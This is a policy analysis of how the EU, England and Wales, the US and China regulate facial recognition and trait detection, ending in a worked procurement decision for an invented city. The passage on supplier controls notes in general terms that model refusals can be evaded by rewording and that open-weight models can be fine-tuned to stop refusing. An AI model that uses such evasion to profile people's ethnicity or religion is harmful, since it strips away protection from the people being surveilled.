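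Three of the consultation's questions asked whether new legislation should cover biometric technologies, inferential technology, and software that recognises clothing or belongings. Including the last of these would bring description search under the law, which the EU's ban does not do. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Biometrics consultation response* (2026) focused on emerging tools because some could be highly relevant to national security policing.

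The government published its answer on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statutory framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies", with specific powers and duties for the bodies authorised to use them. One new oversight body will take over the work of several existing ones. The consultation had proposed to cover only law enforcement, but the framework will extend to other public bodies. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) adds that these are bodies in England and Wales that use biometrics for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work. A council that labels pedestrians to sell advertising might therefore not be covered.

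According to the accompanying Home Office announcement, the new body will be able to seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology, but only in extreme cases. Police will have to use facial recognition on the basis of intelligence, when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers will have to check every technology for bias by age, gender and race. That list omits religion and disability, although a description search can easily disadvantage people on either ground. Shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime will get a separate code.

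The government has been vague about whether its new rules will cover inferential technology, such as emotion scores or alerts about pacing, from the start. It writes of supporting "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies" in the introduction to its response and refers to "current and future technologies" in the announcement, but it doesn't mention inference in either. EconoTimes reports a commitment that systems should rest on sound science and undergo proper evaluation. If Parliament makes that a legal test, emotion recognition should fail it on the evidence that Barrett and colleagues reviewed.

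The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan on 17 November but listed what it leaves open:

- which safeguards Parliament will write into the law itself, and which will go into a code of practice;
- how anyone will measure necessity and proportionality;
- who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable;
- what meaningful oversight will consist of in practice;
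- how national technical and operational standards will emerge;
- how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses;
- whether the new body will have enough money and expertise.

The third item matters most for trait detection. If police forces decide for themselves whether a product works, a vendor needs to persuade only one chief constable with a test on posed photographs. The first item also matters, because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an act.

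All this depends on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not laid before Parliament by 17 November. There seems to be no report of its introduction by early December. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including what governance would keep its use proportionate. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) sets a deadline of 3 February 2027 for evidence, and refers to the government's proposals rather than to a bill. For now, a police force in England that buys trait detection works under the rules that the Home Office found inadequate for wider use of facial recognition.

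Scotland's government, by contrast, intends to make sure that police facial recognition is lawful before any deployment begins, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

### The United States: consent laws and city bans

No federal statute deals specifically with trait detection by camera. The strongest state law, Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, requires companies to give written notice and get consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law negligently and $5,000 if it breaks it recklessly or intentionally. Texas has a similar consent rule, but only its attorney general can enforce it. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition in photographs.

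These laws are poorly suited to trait detection. The Illinois act expressly excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height and hair colour, so it does not cover a search for a tall man with red hair. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Zellmer v. Meta* that the act also does not cover a numerical "face signature" that cannot identify anyone. A company that computes a face's apparent age and then deletes the numbers could make the same argument. The act also exempts government agencies and contractors working for them, so residents of an Illinois city could not use it against their own council's upgrade.

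City bans bind public bodies, and their value depends on how they define the banned technology. Boston's 2020 ban is broader than San Francisco's because it also covers capturing information about a person from the characteristics of their face. It therefore covers ethnicity and emotion labels, but not searches by clothing. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public.

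Washington State allows its agencies to use facial recognition, but they may not apply it to people because of their religion, political views, ethnicity, immigration status or attendance at a lawful event. This rule would cover a watchlist of protesters, which a ban on inferring political views would not. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a disproportionate effect on one group is not enough to prove intent.

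Where no state law applies, the Federal Trade Commission can still act against unfair business practices, as it did against Rite Aid.

### Equal protection and police descriptions

The US Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. If police openly sort people by race, courts apply their strictest test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to use the narrowest means that will serve it. A system that sent officers to everyone it labelled "Hispanic" would be very hard to defend.

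The protection is weaker when a policy does not explicitly use race. Since *Washington v. Davis* in 1976, people who challenge a neutral policy have had to show that the government meant to discriminate, and unequal results alone do not prove it. If the software misidentifies a Black woman because it makes more errors on Black women, she would need more than the error rates to prove intent.

Descriptions of suspects are a further difficulty. In 1992 a woman in Oneonta, a small town in New York State, told police that a young Black man had attacked her and had probably cut his hand. Officers stopped and questioned more than 200 non-white people in the following days. A federal appeals court ruled in *Brown v. City of Oneonta* that this was not a racial classification, because police were acting on a description that also included sex and age. Under that ruling, an officer who uses software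 to search for people matching a witness's description is unlikely to violate the equal-protection clause, even if the search returns hundreds of innocent Black men. Such a search could display 200 faces within seconds, while the Oneonta police needed days to reach that many people, and it is unclear whether a court would see that as a difference in kind.

The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, may offer more protection against tracking. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Baltimore residents who challenged a police programme that photographed the city from aeroplanes. Each person appeared only as a dot, but officers could follow the dots for hours and work out who the people were. The same reasoning could apply to linking sightings of a coat across 5,000 cameras, although other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

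Democrats in Congress have repeatedly proposed a moratorium on federal use of biometric surveillance. The 2023 version defined facial recognition to include logging features of the face, head or body to infer emotions, associations or activities, so it would have stopped federal agencies from using much of the trait detection described here. Congress has not passed the moratorium or a narrower bill from February 2026, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would bar immigration agents from using face recognition.

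### China's rules on companies

China's internet regulator and its Ministry of Public Security issued rules on facial recognition in March 2025, which took effect on 1 June. Organisations must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need for using it. If they rely on consent, they must obtain it separately. They may not make facial recognition the only way to prove identity where another method would do. They may install the equipment in public places only when public security requires it, and they must put up clear signs. They may not install it in hotel rooms or changing rooms. An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities.

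Some of these rules are stricter on companies than anything in American federal law, but they offer little protection against ethnic flagging. A draft from August 2023 would have prohibited using facial recognition to analyse ethnicity, religion or health, with exceptions that included national and public security. The final text does not appear to contain that clause, and it defines facial recognition as identifying people. The ministry that helped issue the final text had drafted the "Uyghur" label in 2017.

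### Banned, conditional or unregulated

In the table, "conditional" means the use is legal if the operator meets certain requirements. "Unregulated" means no rule deals specifically with the use, although general law, such as discrimination law, still applies. The European column leaves out systems used exclusively for national security.

| Use | European Union | England and Wales | United States |
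|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring ethnicity, religion, politics or sexual orientation from faces | Banned | Conditional: equality and data-protection law | Conditional for police; for companies, unregulated in most states |
| Searching footage for a headscarf or other clothing | Conditional: data-protection law, strictest if the aim is to find a religious group | Conditional: the same kind of rules; new framework may cover it | Unregulated in most places |
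| Estimating age or gender | Conditional | Conditional | Unregulated in most places; some city bans reach it |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Conditional | Unregulated in most places |
| Inferring emotions on a street | Conditional: further duties from December 2027 | Conditional; place in the new framework unclear | Unregulated in most places; some city bans reach it |
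| Predicting crime from a face alone | Banned | Conditional | No specific federal ban; constitutional limits on police |
| Live face matching by police | Banned, with three exceptions | Conditional: *Bridges*, data-protection law and police guidance | Banned in some cities, conditional in some states, otherwise unregulated |
| Searching stored footage for a face | Conditional: further duties from December 2027 | Conditional | The same patchwork as for live matching |

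## Choosing safeguards and working through an example

The law lets cities buy much of what vendors offer, so campaigners, regulators and researchers have proposed further safeguards. These act at different stages of the process. Deleting footage removes the image, banning emotion software prevents the inference, filtering search terms stops some flags, and prohibiting face searches at protests limits what police can do with a match.

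### Banning or regulating

In Britain the argument is mostly about live facial recognition, but the promised law may also cover trait detection. Big Brother Watch wants Parliament to prohibit live facial recognition because the technology checks the identity of everyone who walks past, whether or not police suspect them of anything. The group wants the law to cover shops as well as police, and to be similarly strict about software that detects emotion, age, gender or ethnicity.

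Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, goes further in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*. It would prohibit inferential technology without exception, and argues that no legal framework could adequately prevent abuse. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), Liberty, a civil-liberties group whose lawyers acted for Ed Bridges, proposes a ban with exceptions. It would let police use live facial recognition for the most serious crimes, imminent threats to life and searches for missing people, with independent approval each time.

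The government and the police want to use the technology more, under clearer rules. The Home Office is spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports responsible police use, provided data-protection law remains central.

Supporters and critics of facial recognition can both cite public opinion. The Home Office reports strong support for it, while Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports polling in which most Londoners raised concerns. Both findings can be true, since someone can worry about errors and still want the police to use it to find a rapist. The consultation can't settle the matter. According to EconoTimes, it drew 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, which the Home Office did not treat as representative.

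Gikay (2026), a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, makes the most direct academic case against bans in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*. Gikay argues that a ban would deprive police of a useful tool and prevent anyone from gathering the evidence that good rules need. The argument is fair for face matching, because officers can find out whether a match was right. It is much weaker for emotions and hidden traits, because a street trial doesn't reveal what a flagged person felt or believed. Trials can also be hard to end. Big Brother Watch complains that police start them without proper authorisation and then keep the technology, and the Metropolitan Police will keep using the Croydon cameras after their pilot. Law Gazette reports that a study led by researchers at the University of Birmingham and a Chinese law school described such police testing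 as a "Wild West".

Gikay instead proposes layered rules. An act of Parliament would set general principles, regulations and codes would cover particular uses, and only some deployments would need independent approval. *Government consultation on a new legal framework*, by Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, also proposes layers, but with the opposite default. Carrying out the listed activities would be an offence unless the user met the legal conditions, which would be strictest for high-risk uses. This default suits trait detection better, because the buyer would have to show that a product works before anyone uses it on the public.

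### What the Croydon arrests show

The government's preferred evidence is the Croydon pilot, which led to 173 arrests. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras during 24 operations, and there was one false alert. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 passers-by. The pilot is good evidence that police can match faces against a list of wanted people with very few errors.

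Some of these people would probably have escaped ordinary policing. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* mentions a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, and a man wanted for a rape in Croydon that November, whom detectives might have found anyway. The total does not show how many arrests fall into each group, or how many led to a conviction.

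The Home Office also cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year, and a 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls. The cameras may have contributed, but at one arrest every 35 minutes, they would have operated for only about 101 hours, or 2.3% of the six months. To explain the whole fall, they would have had to deter offenders while switched off or lead to the arrest of some very active ones.

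The previous year is also a poor comparison, because police were already using facial recognition in Croydon. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) reports that the fixed cameras followed two years of temporary deployments. In 2024 police scanned 128,518 faces there and made 133 arrests, according to the Greater London Authority's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year* (2025). That is about one arrest for every 970 faces. The pilot scanned almost three times as many per arrest.

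Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* adds that police chose Croydon partly because its crime rate was high. Crime often falls after an unusually bad period even if nobody intervenes, so a fairer test would compare Croydon with several similar places that don't have the cameras.

In a different trial, British Transport Police scanned more than half a million faces in London and made no arrests, with one false positive, according to Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*. At Croydon's arrest rate, they would have made about 180. The arrest rate evidently depends on where the cameras are and who is on the watchlist, so an accurate system can still achieve very little.

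Even so, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police plan to put such cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026. Big Brother Watch wants them to wait for Parliament. Whoever is right, the Croydon figures can't justify ethnicity labels or emotion alerts, because the software there compared faces with pictures of people police already wanted.

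### Controls on the supplier, and control of the footage

Several safeguards depend on the company that supplies the software, and open-weight models weaken all of them. Once a user has downloaded a model, its developer cannot see the user's questions or cut off access, and the user can train the copy on examples of answered questions until it stops refusing. A ban on selling software that detects ethnicity therefore stops companies from advertising it, but a police technician can still ask a general-purpose model to judge a person's ethnicity from an image.

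Developers build their models to refuse some requests. This stops some casual misuse, although rewording a request often gets around the refusal. A company that hosts a model can also notice a customer asking about the religion of 10,000 pedestrians and close the account, but the customer can then switch to a downloaded model.

Trade controls, such as the American restrictions on Hikvision and Dahua, are meant to deny suppliers the parts they need. They are poorly suited to this because the task needs so little hardware, about 118 graphics processors for the whole invented city. Supporters can reply that listing a firm also warns foreign buyers about it, which may hurt the firm more than a shortage of chips.

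Procurement rules give the buyer more influence. The contract can list every permitted function and forbid the rest, as the police board in Berkeley wanted for new features. But many buyers can't judge what vendors offer them. Police officers whom Oswald and colleagues interviewed were susceptible to "snake oil", including ordinary language models that vendors had repackaged as bespoke products. The researchers would require independently certified tools for high-risk uses, so that each council wouldn't have to test everything itself.

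A contract with the vendor also does not bind the police. Liberty describes a £3.2 million plan by Hammersmith and Fulham, a London council, to buy live facial recognition and add AI to 500 existing cameras so that the network can be searched for faces. The council's document acknowledges that the scheme needs a police support team. A council whose scheme involves the police needs a separate agreement with them about what they may search for and how they may use the results.

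The council's most dependable safeguard is to keep less video and restrict who can get it, because anyone can download a model but only the council has the video from its 5,000 cameras. Liberty wants the law to require police to immediately delete the data of people who match nobody in live facial recognition, as police already do. Big Brother Watch accepts that police may sometimes have a case for temporary use of council cameras, but not for constant access.

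A drawback of early deletion is that a victim may report an assault after the video is gone. The council can reduce that risk by letting police ask it to keep video from particular cameras and hours while they investigate a reported crime. Deletion also doesn't prevent live alerts or affect video from shops and doorbells.

### Rules that cover more than faces

A law that covers only faces or biometric data leaves out description search, because the software can find a green coat without measuring the face. Oswald and colleagues report that police forces are already exploring tools that filter footage by clothing, and they cite a trial of BriefCam by police in Cumbria. Oswald and colleagues propose a definition that includes automated tracking of "a person's possessions, clothes/footwear or distinguishing features".

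JUSTICE would define the law's scope by function, so that it covers tools that classify people or infer things about them as well as tools that identify them. Listing technologies instead is easy to get wrong. Privacy International (2026) points out that the government's proposal does not mention gait or iris recognition. Gikay would cover clothing recognition but leave out number-plate readers, which have their own rules, while Liberty would include them because police can use a plate to follow a person. Flock's move from reading plates to searching for people supports Liberty's position.

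Broad rules can also block useful applications. Statewatch's proposed ban on all inferential technology would probably prevent alerts about people who have collapsed, since the term also covers software that infers actions. Gikay gives the example of suicide prevention in prisons. A better rule would ban particular inferences, such as ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, emotion and criminal intent, and require scientific evidence for the others. Liberty supports banning emotion recognition outright, but suggests requiring scientific evidence as a fallback.

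Banning an inference does not stop an operator from searching for headscarves, so the law also has to restrict what people do with the results. Liberty's rule against facial recognition at protests and Washington State's rule on lawful events are both restrictions of this kind. But police still have the footage under such rules, and a later parliament can change the law, as Hungary's did. Deleting the footage protects people who have already marched, even if the law changes later.

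Companies such as Verkada and Flock block certain search terms, but operators can still search for proxies. A council can avoid much of this problem by replacing the text box with a short list of permitted choices, such as type of garment, colour and luggage, that leaves out "headscarf" and "slogan". The operator would lose some useful details, such as a missing girl's headscarf, but could usually search for her coat and bag instead.

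Requiring a warrant works well when the police want a particular person. Liberty would require independent approval for every live deployment but concedes that this isn't feasible for searches of stored images, because there are too many. Police usually search by description because they have no name, so a warrant that names a suspect is little help in those searches. Approval can instead depend on a reported incident and limit the search to a place and time.

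Such limits greatly reduce the number of sightings a search covers. The invented city's cameras record about a million sightings of pedestrians a day, or 200 per camera. Spread evenly over 16 busy hours, each camera's share is 25 sightings in two hours. A search of 50 cameras for two hours would therefore cover about 1,250 sightings, while a search of all the cameras for the whole day would cover a million. The person giving approval might still agree to every request, so Statewatch would require the oversight body to publish how many requests it approves and refuses.

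### Tests, logs and complaints

The government has promised independent tests for bias, but a test is of limited use if the police can change the settings afterwards. Liberty cites reporting that forces knew the software for searching custody pictures was biased and successfully lobbied to use the biased settings. A certificate should therefore cover the software and its cut-off together, and lapse if either changes.

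Testing also has to continue after the software is in use. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from live facial recognition, eight of them for Black people. This imbalance is hard to dismiss as chance, even with so few alerts. Even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, roughly the Black share of the population in Thornton Heath, Croydon, eight or more of the ten alerts would be for Black people only about 1% of the time by chance.

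Published records can reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss. Liberty used the force's deployment logs to show that almost every watchlist in 2025 and early 2026 had about 15,000 to 17,000 people on it, wherever the cameras were. The promised law would let police use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be, but with 16,000 names on the list, almost anywhere in London would meet that condition.

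Public notice works less well. Liberty found that a post on X announcing a Croydon deployment that same day had only 350 views two days later. It proposes 14 days' notice, a central register and signs at the site. Meanwhile, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has weakened the law on internal records. Police must still record who consulted personal data and when, but they no longer have to record why. Statewatch overstates the change when it objects that the Act removed the duty to keep logs.

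People who think a system has wronged them also need somewhere to complain. Scotland has had a code of practice with a complaints route since 2021. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* says the model "works exceptionally well", though the commissioner is judging his own office. A complaints route helps only people who know a camera flagged them, so the council should require officers to tell anyone they stop because of an alert.

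### The invented city's decision

The council has to decide on four features in the vendor's offer: a clothing search for lost children, ethnicity counts, emotion alerts and description watchlists. A legal ban on any of these would rule it out, so suppose that local law permits all four.

The council should accept the lost-child search by clothing, but change its design. A coat is visible, the child benefits from being found, and nobody needs to know anything else about the other people in the footage. The vendor wants to process footage of every pedestrian all day in case somebody needs a search later, but the city can wait to process it until a parent reports a child missing.

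Two hours of video from 50 cameras, at one frame a second, comes to 360,000 frames. A graphics processor that can follow 50 live cameras at 30 frames a second processes 1,500 frames a second, so it could find the people in this footage in about four minutes. Eight processors would need half a minute. Decoding the video and comparing the clothes will add time, which the vendor should measure. The council would not need a permanent index of everyone's clothing and would save most of the $2.1 million a year for tracking.

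If 2% of the 1,250 sightings resemble a child in a red coat, the operator has about 25 pictures to check. The same search across the whole city for the full day would return 20,000. The operator should send officers to the place and not give the location to whoever reported the child missing, because a violent parent could otherwise use the service to find a family in hiding.

Gikay suggests that such tools should have to beat people doing the same task. The council can stage 100 searches for volunteers, half with the software and half with staff looking through the video as they do now. The margin of error on the difference between the halves is up to about 20 percentage points, so the trial would detect a large benefit but could miss a small one. Some of the searches should take place after dark, and the volunteers should include wheelchair users and people with a range of skin tones.

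**Ethnicity counts should be refused.** As in St Petersburg, the software has to label each person before it can count them, and the total can be badly wrong. Suppose 5% of passers-by belong to a minority, and the software correctly labels 90% of them but wrongly labels 5% of everyone else as members. Out of 100,000 passers-by, it will label 9,250 as belonging to the minority, when the true number is 5,000.

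A statistician could correct the total if the error rates were known. But to measure those rates on its own streets, the council would have to ask a sample of people about their ethnicity, and it could estimate the total directly from their answers. A voluntary survey of 1,000 passers-by would estimate a 5% share to within about 1.4 percentage points, apart from any bias in who agrees to answer.

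**The council should refuse emotion alerts.** Liberty, Gikay, and Oswald and colleagues all doubt the science, although Gikay would leave a legal route open. Suppose 100 of the day's 100,000 passers-by are angry. Angry people scowl about 30% of the time, so if the software catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will send about 1,000 false alerts for 30 correct ones. A vendor with better evidence can ask the council to reconsider, but passing a test would not be enough, because software that accurately read everyone's mood would be more intrusive. An alert for someone lying on the ground is a separate product, which the council can test separately.

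**The council should accept description watchlists only under strict conditions, and not in the first year.** A live alert could help police find a man who has just stabbed somebody, but it can also send them to everyone dressed like him. The council should first see a year of logs from the lost-child search. After that, it could allow alerts for a missing person or an immediate threat to life, each limited to 50 cameras and four hours. Somebody outside the police should approve each alert by telephone before it starts. The European rule that lets police start first and apply for approval within 24 hours would not work here, because the alert would have ended before anyone reviewed it.

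Before the alert starts, the operator should test the description on the previous day's video from the same cameras, which is available because the city keeps footage for seven days. If more than five people match, the description is too vague. An officer must also have a reason besides the alert to stop anyone, as Gikay recommends for clothing recognition.

| Feature | Test to pass | Log to keep | Event that ends the contract |
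|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-child search | Finds the volunteer within ten minutes in at least 40 of 50 staged searches, and more often than staff do without it | Report number, description, operator, cameras, hours searched, pictures opened, outcome | The software runs a search without a valid report number, or keeps its index for more than 24 hours |
| Ethnicity counts | To confirm the refusal, an auditor finds no ethnicity field in the software, its stored data or its exports | Every change to the labels and to the questions put to a model | The software computes an ethnicity label, even if nobody sees it |
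| Emotion alerts | To reopen the question, results match what several hundred passers-by said they felt | Every change to the alert settings | The vendor switches the alerts on, or tests them on the public |
| Description watchlists | The description picks out no more than five people in the previous day's video | Approval, description, start and end times, every alert, what the officers did | An alert starts without approval or continues after it should have expired |

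These events end the vendor's contract because they are software failures or breaches by the company. If an operator invents a missing child to justify a search, the council should suspend the service, tell the people affected where it can, and refer the operator for discipline. The council's agreement with the police should let it withdraw police access for the same misuse.

The contract should expire after 12 months unless the council votes to renew it after reading the auditor's report, because a trial without an end date could easily become permanent. The pass marks should be published before the trial begins. If the vendor refuses to sell the lost-child search without the rest of the package, the council should decline the upgrade and have its staff keep searching the existing footage by eye.
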